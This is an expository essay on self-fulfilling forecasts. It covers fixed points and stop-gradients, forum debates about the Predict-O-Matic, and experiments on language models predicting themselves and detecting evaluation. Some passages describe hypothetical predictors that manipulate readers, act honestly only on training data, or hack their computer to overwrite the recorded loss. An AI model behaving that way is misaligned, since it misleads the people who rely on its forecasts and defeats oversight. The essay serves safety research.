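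This applies to the newspaper case in which depositors react to the forecast they have come to expect. Suppose the newspaper learns a value for each figure it could print, without a stop-gradient. When it tries an unusual figure, the depositors' behaviour doesn't change, so the score for that figure reflects only its accuracy. Up to rounding, the newspaper can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. If depositors instead react to each printed figure, the same learner finds the 100% forecast.

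Every environment whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, by a fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's. Some have several. For example, when a learner plays a coordination game against an opponent that copies its policy, and the reward is 2 for matching on the first action and 1 for matching on the second, there are three ratifiable policies: always choosing the first action, always choosing the second, or choosing the first a third of the time, which gives an average reward of only two-thirds.

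A learner may also fail to reach any ratifiable policy. One common type takes its highest-rated action except on a small, shrinking share of occasions, when it explores. In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is an even split, which this learner never plays, so its policy can't converge. While it goes to one city 99% of the time, Death is nearly always there too, and the learner's average reward is about 0.2, compared with 5 for the even split.

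Another type, the softmax learner, randomizes more smoothly and gradually reduces its randomness. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which being caught in Aleppo still earns a reward of 5, so the ratifiable policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Over 20,000 runs at each of many settings, the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

They also constructed the three-action Repellor Problem, in which this patience doesn't help. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner near that policy is drawn away from it. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. The problem is the counterpart of a bank whose only self-consistent forecast is one that learning moves away from, as it does from 60%. That can't happen with a continuous f and two outcomes, but it can with more actions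 or outcomes.

Bell and colleagues mention learning the value of whole policies as a possible remedy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and implements an agent that plans to maximize its lowest expected reward over a set of possibilities, including Newcomb-like ones. This is an improvement for an agent that is supposed to earn rewards, but evaluating a forecaster's whole policies by their scores would restore the influence that the stop-gradient removes from training.

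### Is ratifiability a good standard?

Critics of causal decision theory point out that agents who take one box leave Newcomb's problem richer. The encyclopedia gives two replies. The usual one is that the problem rewards irrationality. The conciliatory one is that a rational person would, before the predictor looks, become disposed to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational when the time comes.

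The second reply is awkward for forecasting because developers choose their forecaster's disposition before readers form expectations. If they chose it for its score, they would want a forecaster that prints 100%, because depositors who came to expect that figure would make it score best. The case for self-consistent forecasts therefore has to be that readers can rely on them, not that they score best. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have that reason.

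Ratifiable policies can also earn much less reward than the alternatives. Bell and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which loses 3 per round on average. Always playing rock would draw every round. In their simulations, learners kept cycling between moves, and the cycles grew longer.

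Isaac Levi raised a different objection, that deliberators have no degrees of belief about what they will do. If he is right, deliberational theories lack the probabilities they start from. Joyce replies that deliberators may assign such probabilities, although bets can't measure them, since a bet on one's own act changes the reasons for performing it. The objection matters less for a forecaster, because finding a fixed point requires knowing only what would follow from printing each figure, not how likely the forecaster is to print it.

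Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem challenges causal decision theory. Mary, a good shot, is considering whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him would be very good for her, and missing would be disastrous. Nearly everyone who decides to shoot does so because of a brain lesion that also makes them miss. Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, and so probably doesn't have the lesion. Given those beliefs, causal decision theory favours shooting, but most people think she shouldn't.

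*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends causal decision theory with the Simple Response, which it compares with the answers of Arntzenius and Joyce. The deliberational answer is that the first calculation uses beliefs that Mary will not keep. As she leans towards shooting, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, so shooting looks worse. A newspaper makes the same mistake if it prints the risk that followed its last forecast and assumes that the new forecast will not change it.

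This answer isn't fully satisfying in Mary's case. Her deliberation may end where shooting and not shooting look equally good, and on Joyce's view she is then permitted to shoot. A forecaster with a strictly proper scoring rule never faces that tie, because at each equilibrium exactly one report is best.

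## Whether a trained model's own reasoning respects the cut

The stop-gradient is an instruction to the training software that limits how each update can change the weights. It does not limit what the trained network computes with them. Even if no update ever rewarded a network for influencing outcomes, the network could still work out how readers will react and choose its forecasts accordingly.

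### Four models that fit the same archive

Suppose the newspaper's developers train a system on archived data about banks that its forecasts never affected, then freeze the weights and begin publishing its forecasts. The system forecasts the risk of a run at the bank in the running example, whose accounts imply a 30% risk if nobody publishes anything. The table compares four models that such training could produce.

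| Model | How it arrives at a forecast | Forecast for an archived bank with a 30% risk | Published forecast | Risk after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | Estimates the risk from the accounts and ignores its readers | 30% | 30% | 24.6% | 0.623 |
| Solver | Starts from the same estimate and adjusts it until it matches the risk expected after publication | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
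| Maximizer | Picks the figure with the best expected score, counting readers' reactions | 30% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |
| Chooser | Finds every self-consistent forecast and picks one to serve another aim, here the most dramatic headline | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.820 |

Forecasts don't affect archived outcomes, so the influence map for an archived bank with a 30% risk is flat at 30%. Its only fixed point is 30%, which the solver and the chooser both report. The maximizer also reports 30%, because an honest report scores best under a strictly proper scoring rule when the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

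All four models therefore give the same forecasts on the archive and earn the same scores. Once they are accurate, the average update to each is zero. A Bayesian learner couldn't tell them apart either, because each outcome multiplies the weights of all four by the same number. Even after a million banks, their relative weights would not have changed.

Publishing the forecasts gives the developers only limited new evidence. The blind model and the maximizer both overstate the risk by exactly 5.4 points, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes couldn't tell from the error which system had failed to account for its readers and which had exploited them. The solver and the chooser would both pass the audit.

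In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson studied this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it predicts. They consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety but think it is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to train for it.

They also list differences that an archive can't reveal. One is how a model would act when it faces many questions. The two forms of the quadratic score, −(p − y)² and 1 − 2(p − y)², are interchangeable as goals for a single question but not for a running total. An accurate forecast of 90% adds, on average, −0.09 to the first total and 0.82 to the second. A model that maximized the first total would therefore do best if people stopped asking it questions, while one that maximized the second would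 do best with a rapid stream of easy ones.

Models can also differ in whether they aim to score well in foresight or in hindsight. Suppose the newspaper prints a 10% risk on Monday, and on Wednesday someone asks the system whether the bank's largest depositor will leave. A model that aims for the best expected score at the time of each forecast gives its honest estimate, but one that aims for scores that look good once everything is known might shade Wednesday's answer to keep depositors calm, so that Monday's forecast comes true. The archive gives neither model a chance to do this, so both score the same on it.

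The fact that the training data don't rule out the maximizer is, on its own, a weak reason to fear it. A model that forecasts accurately on the archive but forecasts 0% for every bank after publication also fits the data perfectly, as do countless other broken models. Anyone who expects one particular model needs a further reason, such as that gradient descent finds it more easily than the others.

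### What simplicity favours

Researchers often assume that training favours simple models among those that fit the data equally well. Rubi and Johannes use this assumption to argue that training is more likely to produce an honest reporter than a score maximizer. Both have to estimate the probability of a run, but the maximizer then has to calculate which report would score best, and on the archive this extra calculation never changes the answer.

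This argument supports the blind model, and perhaps the solver, if the maximizer's extra calculation requires additional resources. It may require few in a network that already searches for good answers to many kinds of question. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who mentored Treutlein and Hudson, argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well, so training is likely to find models that use it.

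A 2019 dispute about the Predict-O-Matic, the imaginary forecasting machine in Demski's story, also centred on simplicity. John_Maxwell suggested that machine-learning algorithms are by default "Cartesian dualists" about themselves. If the training data mention the machine, its model of the world will include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that makes good predictions, just as it includes banks and depositors. Nothing in the model would mark that object as the system doing the predicting unless someone wrote special code to do so.

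On this view, checking a forecast against its own effects is an additional step. John_Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be in a month, and plans a column saying so. The analyst then realizes that the column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would remain true after people read it. A plain predictor would skip the check and publish the first column. It also couldn't use its own answer as an input, because it has no answer until it finishes calculating.

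Hubinger replied in the comments that simplicity counts against the dualist predictor. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor that it needs a model of itself, a dualist network stores the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of the machine called the Predict-O-Matic. A network that used one set of machinery for both would be simpler, so training should favour it.

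John_Maxwell objected that a predictor's machinery isn't part of the data it has to describe. For example, a file-compression program doesn't compress its own source code unusually well, and a network wouldn't be good at predicting some of its own weights from the others. Hubinger answered that training favours short descriptions of the model, not of the data, and that the relevant knowledge is about the network's outputs, not its weights. John_Maxwell conceded that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model in some ways, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. They did not reach agreement. Experiments on self-prediction now provide evidence on part of the question.

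The bank example shows what follows if Hubinger is right. To estimate the risk, the network has to estimate what the newspaper will print, because depositors react to it. If it reuses its forecasting machinery to do this, its forecast depends on itself, and the calculation can settle only where the forecast matches the estimate of what will be printed. Merging the predictor with its self-model therefore turns a blind model into something like the solver. But this doesn't push the network toward forecasting 100%, or toward 90% over 10%.

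Hubinger's argument also depends on what the training data contains. He asked why a predictor would build a model of itself if its data contained nothing about it. An archive of bank accounts gives it no reason to, but a large collection of internet text might, because it includes many descriptions of AI systems and their users.

### When the training data include published forecasts

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought much of the dispute came from people assuming different training data without saying so. He agreed with John_Maxwell that a predictor trained on a fixed archive and then frozen would probably be dualistic. But if developers let the predictor make forecasts about the real world and trained it on what happened next, he expected training to select models that represent their own effects and find fixed points, because those models' predictions would come true.

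John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. Finnveden answered that developers could easily set up such training while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning, if they didn't realize the forecasts could affect the outcomes.

The formula for the accuracy term supports Finnveden on outputs. When training with the cut uses outcomes that followed publication, the average gradient for the blind model's 30% is 4(0.246 − 0.3) = −0.216, and it is the same for the maximizer's 100%. Training lowers both forecasts and leaves the solver's 10% and the chooser's 90% alone. Training on feedback data therefore penalizes inaccurate forecasts, whether they come from ignorance or manipulation, but the data give no evidence about why a model printed an accurate one.

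The effect on the model's reasoning is less clear. As training corrects the blind model, it could learn that banks with such accounts suffer runs 10% of the time, without representing depositors or newspapers. It would then be as accurate as the solver unless readers' reactions changed, for example because the paper lost most of its circulation. If circulation already varied across the training data, a model that represented readers would be more accurate than one that had memorized a single figure for each kind of bank.

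The maximizer's correction is similarly ambiguous. Training lowers its forecast from 100%, but could do so either by weakening its search for high scores or by leaving that search unchanged and distorting its estimate of how depositors react. The gradient at the output is the same in both cases.

Finnveden also proposed a thought experiment without gradients, in which an algorithm randomly changes the model after each forecast, in proportion to how wrong the forecast was. He was fairly confident that the algorithm would end up searching for fixed points. The bank example suggests that it would not, because the model stays longest where its errors are smallest and so changes least. In that example, the smallest average error comes from printing 100% rather than from any self-consistent forecast. His conclusion holds for training that corrects each forecast towards its outcome, but not for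 training by trial and error.

### A rough self-model can determine the forecast

John_Maxwell gave a second argument in defence of the dualist predictor. To predict its own next forecast in detail, the machine would have to simulate itself, and the simulated machine would have to do the same. Some safeguard would presumably stop this and substitute a rough description, such as that the machine tends to make gloomy forecasts that come true. John_Maxwell thought that a machine using this description might repeat its gloomy forecasts, but wouldn't select them for being self-fulfilling.

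A commenter called Bunthut showed by example that a trained predictor's own reasoning could fail to respect the cut. The predictor in the example believes that "the metal box on your desk" always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The box is the predictor, but its model of the world doesn't include that fact. Its owner asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well she looks after them, which depends on what the box tells her.

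The predictor therefore works out what probability the box will give. If her records are insecure, she will keep more on paper and need more paperclips, so the box will give the lowest probability that would be accurate once she heard it. That accuracy also makes it the correct answer to her question, so the predictor gives it.

This answers the objection that a predictor can't know its own output in advance. Bunthut writes that "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple". The rough description gives the predictor a shortcut for predicting its own output, and the description is accurate because the predictor uses it.

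The same thing can happen at the newspaper. Suppose a system believes that the paper always prints the highest self-consistent forecast. It finds that the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, expects the paper to print 90%, and reports 90%. If it believed that the paper always prints the lowest one, it would report 10%. Every later outcome would confirm either belief. The system's forecasts would match those of a system that chose them because it preferred panic or calm, although it has no preference between the two.

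Removing a predictor's goals may not make it indifferent, because the bias in this case lies in a belief, and the belief is true. However, Bunthut stipulated that belief and gave no reason to think training would produce it. An archive of unaffected banks neither refutes nor supports it. The example shows that a predictor that can work out how people will react to each answer needs very little self-knowledge to favour one outcome consistently.

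Asking conditional questions may not remove the problem. John_Maxwell suggested asking the machine whether its harmful forecasts would continue if people took some action. Bunthut pointed out that the people who take that action may be mostly people the machine has told to take it, so the answer would still depend on the machine's forecasts. Bunthut thought it might be safe to ask only what would happen if the questioner did something immediately, before hearing anything new.

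John_Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply enough how a dualist predictor might go wrong. Bunthut won it, with $10 added as interest because the decision was late.

### Anticipating where training would end

Demski described a related way for a predictor to reach fixed points. A predictor that has been in use for some time may guess roughly what it is about to predict. If it also learns that its forecasts shift in a regular direction as people react to them, it can anticipate the shift and, as Demski put it, "jump ahead". Some of the convergence that would have taken many rounds of publishing and retraining then happens inside the predictor. Demski added that this is haphazard and gives much weaker guarantees than a deliberate search for fixed points. If the predictor's outputs change too quickly, it can't learn them in enough detail to anticipate them.

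John_Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describes how nested simulations could do the same thing. Suppose a predictor simulates itself, the simulated predictor simulates itself, and so on, until one simulation runs out of computing power and crashes. The simulation just above the crash predicts what will happen if nobody publishes a forecast. The one above that predicts what will happen if the newspaper prints the first prediction, and each further level, up to the real predictor, applies the influence map once more.

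The table shows this process for the bank, where the risk without a forecast is 30%, and for the coast road, assuming a 60% probability of a jam without a forecast.

| Times the predictor allows for readers' reactions | Bank: forecast | Bank: true risk | Road: forecast | Road: true probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 24.6% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 24.6% | 19.5% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 15.5% | 90% | 0% |
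| 3 | 15.5% | 12.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 11.2% | 100% | 0% |

Full retraining would produce the same figures, and the same conditions apply. The bank forecast approaches 10% because 30% lies in the basin of attraction of 10%. If the bank's risk without a forecast were 70%, the forecast would approach 90%. On the coast road, adding levels of reasoning doesn't help, because the forecast depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. A predictor that stops after one level accounts for readers' reactions to a forecast other than the one it publishes, so it is neither blind nor self-consistent.

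Rubi and Johannes propose stopping the recursion. In their version, the oracle predicts a world in which a fixed assumption about its output, or a much simpler oracle, stands in for its own predictions. This gives a single answer without a search for a fixed point. If the stand-in always reported 30% for the bank, the newspaper would print 24.6%, and the true risk would be 19.5%. The printed figure would be about five points too high, and the developers would still have to decide what the stand-in reports.

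If a model searches for fixed points and finds several, Rubi and Johannes expect it to output either the first one it reaches or the one with the highest expected score. They also conjecture that the fixed points will tend to look good to the people who receive the forecast, since people who expected a bad result from their own actions would act differently. They note an exception when each person gains by joining in, as when investors sell because they expect the market to fall. A bank run is similar, since a 90% forecast of a run gives every depositor good reason to withdraw.

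None of this requires the predictor to recognize itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that treats another forecaster as always right. Suppose the Gazette's system treats the Herald this way. It drafts an account of the coming week in which the Herald prints 30%, then calculates that the risk would be 24.6%. Since the Herald is supposed to be always right, the system revises the Herald's forecast in its account. That changes the depositors' behaviour, so the system keeps revising until it reaches a self-consistent forecast for the bank. This would happen even if the system's model of the world contained no trace of the system itself. John_Maxwell conceded that such revisions might not always reach a fixed point, but maintained that a good search would tend to find one, because self-consistent accounts are among the most plausible.

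John_Maxwell added an example based on beam search, a method of generating text that keeps only the most probable drafts at each stage. In a simple version, a language model writes a news story in which a trusted system is asked whether the bank will suffer a run and answers yes or no. Suppose that both answers are equally likely, and that "yes" affects depositors as a printed forecast of 100% would and "no" as a forecast of 0% would. The story in which the system answers yes and a run follows has a probability of 47.3%, and the story in which it answers no and the bank survives has a probability of 46.0%. The two stories in which the system is wrong together have a probability of 6.8%.

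A search for the single most probable story returns the one with the run, even though each probability in it is accurate and the language model may have learned them all from an archive with the cut in place. The search compares whole stories, including what the answer causes, so it picks the prediction that most reliably fulfils itself. In this case the program that runs the model, rather than the weights, restores the influence term.

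Arguments of this kind depend mainly on the predictor's capability. Whatever its training data, a predictor can reason ahead to a fixed point only if it can foresee how depositors will react to its forecast. A predictor with that ability may reach a fixed point even if none of its own forecasts ever influenced an outcome in its training data.

### Inner optimizers in predictors

The maximizer and the chooser are both inner optimizers, because they search for outputs that serve some goal. On AXRP, Hubinger argued for defining inner optimizers by what happens inside them. In his view, a definition based on behaviour, such as whether it is useful to describe the model as pursuing goals, would make it hard to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

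Demski had argued that supervised training discourages a predictor from making later questions easier, because patterns that bore none of the loss from the manipulation share its benefits. *Partial Agency* names an inner optimizer as an exception. The same structure distorts Monday's forecast and exploits the easier question on Friday, and few other patterns in the network are capable enough to exploit it as well, so that structure receives most of the reward. Demski also noted that an inner optimizer may never manipulate anything during training. It could give short-sighted answers to every training question while having goals that extend further. He concluded more generally that an indifferent selection process need not produce indifferent agents.

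In the discussion of that post, Wei Dai raised a more specific worry, that supervised learning might produce a model whose goal is for the computer to record a low loss. Such a model would answer a very wide range of questions well, since good answers keep the recorded loss low. But if it came to understand the computer it was running on, it might find an answer that exploits a software flaw and use it to take over the machine and overwrite the recorded loss or the correct answer. The stop-gradient treats the correct answer as a constant, but a model with this goal would have no reason to do so.

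One reply was that training tends to produce goals that are simple and easy to state in terms of a model's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA, which they could not represent without a sophisticated understanding of the world. By this argument, a predictor is unlikely to acquire a goal about a location in computer memory, which is similarly hard to represent. Dai answered that simple goals would do slightly worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough training and computing power might eventually favour the loss itself as a goal.

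The bank archive shows how errors in the data could produce that pressure. Suppose the clerk who compiled it recorded every merger as a run. If a merging bank's true risk was 2%, a model that forecasts the true risk scores −0.92, while a model that forecasts the clerk's entry, 100%, scores 1. Training therefore favours the model that predicts the entry. This is still far from Dai's scenario, because predicting a file's contents is different from having the goal of changing them.

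Another participant described how the goal might shift without further training. Suppose a predictor starts with the intended goal of accurate answers and keeps improving its model of the world while in use. It eventually learns about the memory location where the computer stores the correct answer, and notices that the stored value always matches the correct answer. Its goal might then shift partly or wholly to the memory location. This argument assumes that the predictor is capable enough to learn about the memory location, that it has a goal, and that goals can shift between associated concepts.

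Vanessa Kosoy's version concerns Bayesian predictors, whose hypotheses may include models of intelligent agents with aims. Such an agent could predict correctly to keep its hypothesis's weight high, then make one forecast designed to have irreversible effects. The hypothesis would gain weight if the forecast fulfilled itself and lose weight if it proved false, though perhaps only after the effects had occurred. The agent's forecast matters only if its hypothesis has enough weight to affect the published average, and updating on an archive doesn't change that weight relative to honest hypotheses that predict the archive equally well.

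One commenter on *Partial Agency* expected that models which use all their influence would often be simpler than models which ignore some of it, because ignoring it is mathematically odd. Demski accepted the point about simplicity, but answered that if training discourages manipulation, manipulators must lose in the long run, however common they are at first. This answer works for feedback data on which manipulation reduces accuracy. On an archive, a model's predictions can't affect the outcomes, so a manipulator loses no accuracy and training doesn't eliminate it.

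Training on an archive could still penalize a manipulator for its mistakes. To fit the data, it has to recognize which banks are live and exploit its influence only on those, while behaving honestly on archived ones. Suppose a maximizer uses the logarithmic rule and mistakes one archived bank in a hundred for a live one, printing 97.3% for each of those when the risk is 30%. After 1,000 archived banks, a Bayesian learner's odds on the maximizer against the blind model would typically have fallen by a factor of about 200 million. A neural network doesn't keep such odds, but its updates would also weaken whatever caused the errors. A partly trained model is likely to make many such errors, so gradient descent may remove the tendency to manipulate before the model becomes good enough to hide it.

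That protection disappears if the two kinds of bank are easy to tell apart. A model might learn to recognize live questions, perhaps just from the date on a bank's accounts, before it learned anything about exploiting its influence.

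## What experiments show about language models predicting themselves

To allow for its influence, a model has to connect its own output with the figure that depositors will read. It could do this by anticipating its output or by recognizing a published forecast as its own. Neither ability is strictly necessary for reaching a self-fulfilling answer, since Bunthut's predictor reached one through a belief about a metal box that it never identified with itself. But a predictor with these abilities could correct for its influence, or exploit it, much more directly. Researchers have tested language models for both abilities, and for the ability to tell training from deployment, which a model would need in order to manipulate only on live questions.

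### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, gave a model a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model for some property of the answer it would give, such as the second letter, without letting it write out any reasoning. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. On kinds of prompt not included in this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%.

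The models might simply have learned patterns that anyone could find in the examples. To check, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour, in the same number and mix.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

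GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap; GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 points.

In another test, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although the second round of training included no questions about its new behaviour.

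Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. In an earlier version of the paper (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, better than by guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" It predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. The training did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

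A model that answers immediately could probably learn to anticipate the probability it prints, because the output is short. A forecast that follows pages of reasoning would be harder to anticipate, like the film review. The bank question is also circular, unlike the experiment's questions, because the risk depends on the forecast. The experiment therefore suggests that a model could do one step of the solver's calculation, but leaves open whether it would repeat that step until the figures agreed. The models also needed training that rewarded self-prediction, which an archive of banks doesn't provide.

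*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Laine and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use. A model with the same weakness might work out that 10% and 90% are both fixed points and still be unable to predict which one it will output.

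### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI systems in general

Other comparisons between a model and an outside observer have found no advantage for the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a study by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

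*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied the same idea to sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, and other models judged that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the other models were just as accurate. A model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature, which suggests that it was inferring the temperature from the prompt.

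Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder's models used information that outsiders lacked, but argue that a model can simulate its own response without representing its internal states as such. This objection matters less for forecasting than for the question of whether models introspect, because the solver needs only the figure, which simulation would supply.

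*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models from six companies and labs how often they would, for example, cave in to pushback or lie under pressure, and compared their answers with measured rates in nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of the situations, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Their behaviour was more strongly correlated with their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with the average of what other models predicted about themselves (0.35). Larger models predicted AI behaviour somewhat better in some tests, but they were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

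Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model computes a single answer while processing the question, so training only has to connect the report to information that is already there. In their view, no single computation contains how often the model does something across many situations.

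Both kinds of knowledge could matter to the newspaper. If depositors react to the printed figure, the model needs to anticipate a single answer. If they move their money the night before because they know what the paper usually prints, the model needs to know its own habits. Bunthut's example also depended on a belief about a habit. These results suggest that a language model would base such a belief on general ideas about AI systems, but the belief need not start out accurate, because holding it can make it true.

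Training a model to describe its habits can also change them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". After one round, all four predicted the gap much better, but the training had shifted the gap itself, by 0.27 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. They conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing its behaviour before training.

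This is a retraining loop in which the model's own behaviour takes the place of the depositors. Each round's labels come from the model as it was before that round. Gemma came close to a fixed point immediately because training barely changed its behaviour, just as a forecaster with little influence converges quickly.

### Recognizing one's own text

The evidence on self-recognition is weaker. *Know Thyself?* (2025) showed ten models texts written by all ten and asked each model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most models scored below that. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

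St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and found that how well models recognize their own text depends heavily on the format, such as whether a model compares two texts or judges one, and whether the text appears as a user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Models also tended to claim text they judged to be good as their own, which can look like self-recognition when their own text is better. Fine-tuning improved recognition, even in formats the training had not used.

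Models may respond differently to their own text without being able to report that it is theirs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next word as they read answers to 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was near zero in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is equivalent to choosing among a third fewer next words. Lower uncertainty doesn't establish that a model identifies itself as the author, since its own text may just be easier for it to continue.

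A number such as "10%" has no recognizable style, so a forecaster would have to identify its own published forecasts from context, such as a line in the article naming the system. Style could matter more for written forecasts, and it could also matter when a model trains on text written by an earlier version of itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this last case as something similar to self-reference in the training data.

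### Telling training from deployment

The closest evidence concerns whether models can tell when someone is testing them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports a study by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models distinguished evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use better than chance, but less well than a simple human baseline.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, to separate evaluations from deployment text. In every model, the best probe ranked a random evaluation above a random deployment text more than 70% of the time. In the Olmo 3 models, whose training stages are public, the distinction was already present before fine-tuning, when the models had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning made it clearer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025)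 also found the distinction in models that had not been trained to make it.

A signal at the 70% level would help a maximizer little. If the signal followed bell curves of equal width for live and archived questions, a maximizer that mistook 1% of archived questions for live ones would recognize only about 6% of the live ones. But 70% is the lowest figure across models, and bank records carry easier clues, such as dates.

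Training can give a model a clue that it is being trained, whatever questions it is asked. Developers sometimes use dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's activations during training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) applied either dropout or random noise while a model read one sentence, then asked which sentence they had disturbed. All eight models tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. The Olmo models acquired the ability during their initial training on text. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B could also tell without examples whether the disturbance was dropout or noise, and were more accurate when it was stronger. According to a summary by LawZero, the organisation developing Bengio's "Scientist AI", Qwen3-32B did worse when the examples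 in its prompt swapped the names of the two disturbances, which suggests it already associated each name with the right one.

Fornasiere and colleagues discuss a possible "training awareness" signal that would work on any data, but their experiment didn't test whether a model would change its behaviour in response. Singh and colleagues found that four other models often mistook an unusual prompt for tampering with their activations, so models' reports of tampering may reflect a general sense that something is odd. That sense would be enough for a maximizer to recognize training, provided the oddness reliably accompanied it.

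### Forecasts that move the price they predict

Economists have run the nearest thing to a direct test, using laboratory markets where the price depends on what participants forecast. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, replaced the human participants with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The copies forecast the price for 50 rounds and earned less the larger their squared error. In one market, high forecasts raised the price, and in the other they lowered it:

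price = (20/21)(average forecast + 3)

price = (20/21)(123 − average forecast)

with a little random noise added to each. The fixed point is 60 in both. When the models could see their reasoning from the last three rounds and their answers varied enough, the price converged quickly in the second market, swinging from side to side, and more slowly in the first.

Gradual correction would produce this pattern, as it does for the coast road, even if the models didn't reason about their influence. If they had repeated the last price, the price would have approached 60 equally slowly in both markets, because the two slopes are the same size. If they had averaged the last price with their last forecast, the distance from 60 would have shrunk by about 2% per round in the first market and 98% in the second.

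Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (*Machine Spirits*, 2026) tested 15 models in a market where the price is the average forecast of the next price, plus 3, all divided by 1.05. A constant price of 60 is self-consistent, and so is any path on which the price's distance above 60 grows by 5% per round. Some frontier models kept the price at 60, while other models produced bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three rounds. A self-consistent path starting at 70 would take about 65 rounds to reach 300, so for a bubble to form from there within the experiment's 50 rounds, the price would have to exceed the models' forecasts at some point. Saxena and colleagues found that the models' behaviour generally didn't fit the hypothesis of self-consistent expectations.

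When frontier models shared a market with trend-following models, they stopped forecasting a price of 60 and followed the trend too. This could earn them more, but it could also make the price more volatile. A model aiming only for accurate forecasts would do the same, because the trend followers were moving the price, so the switch is not clear evidence of exploitation.

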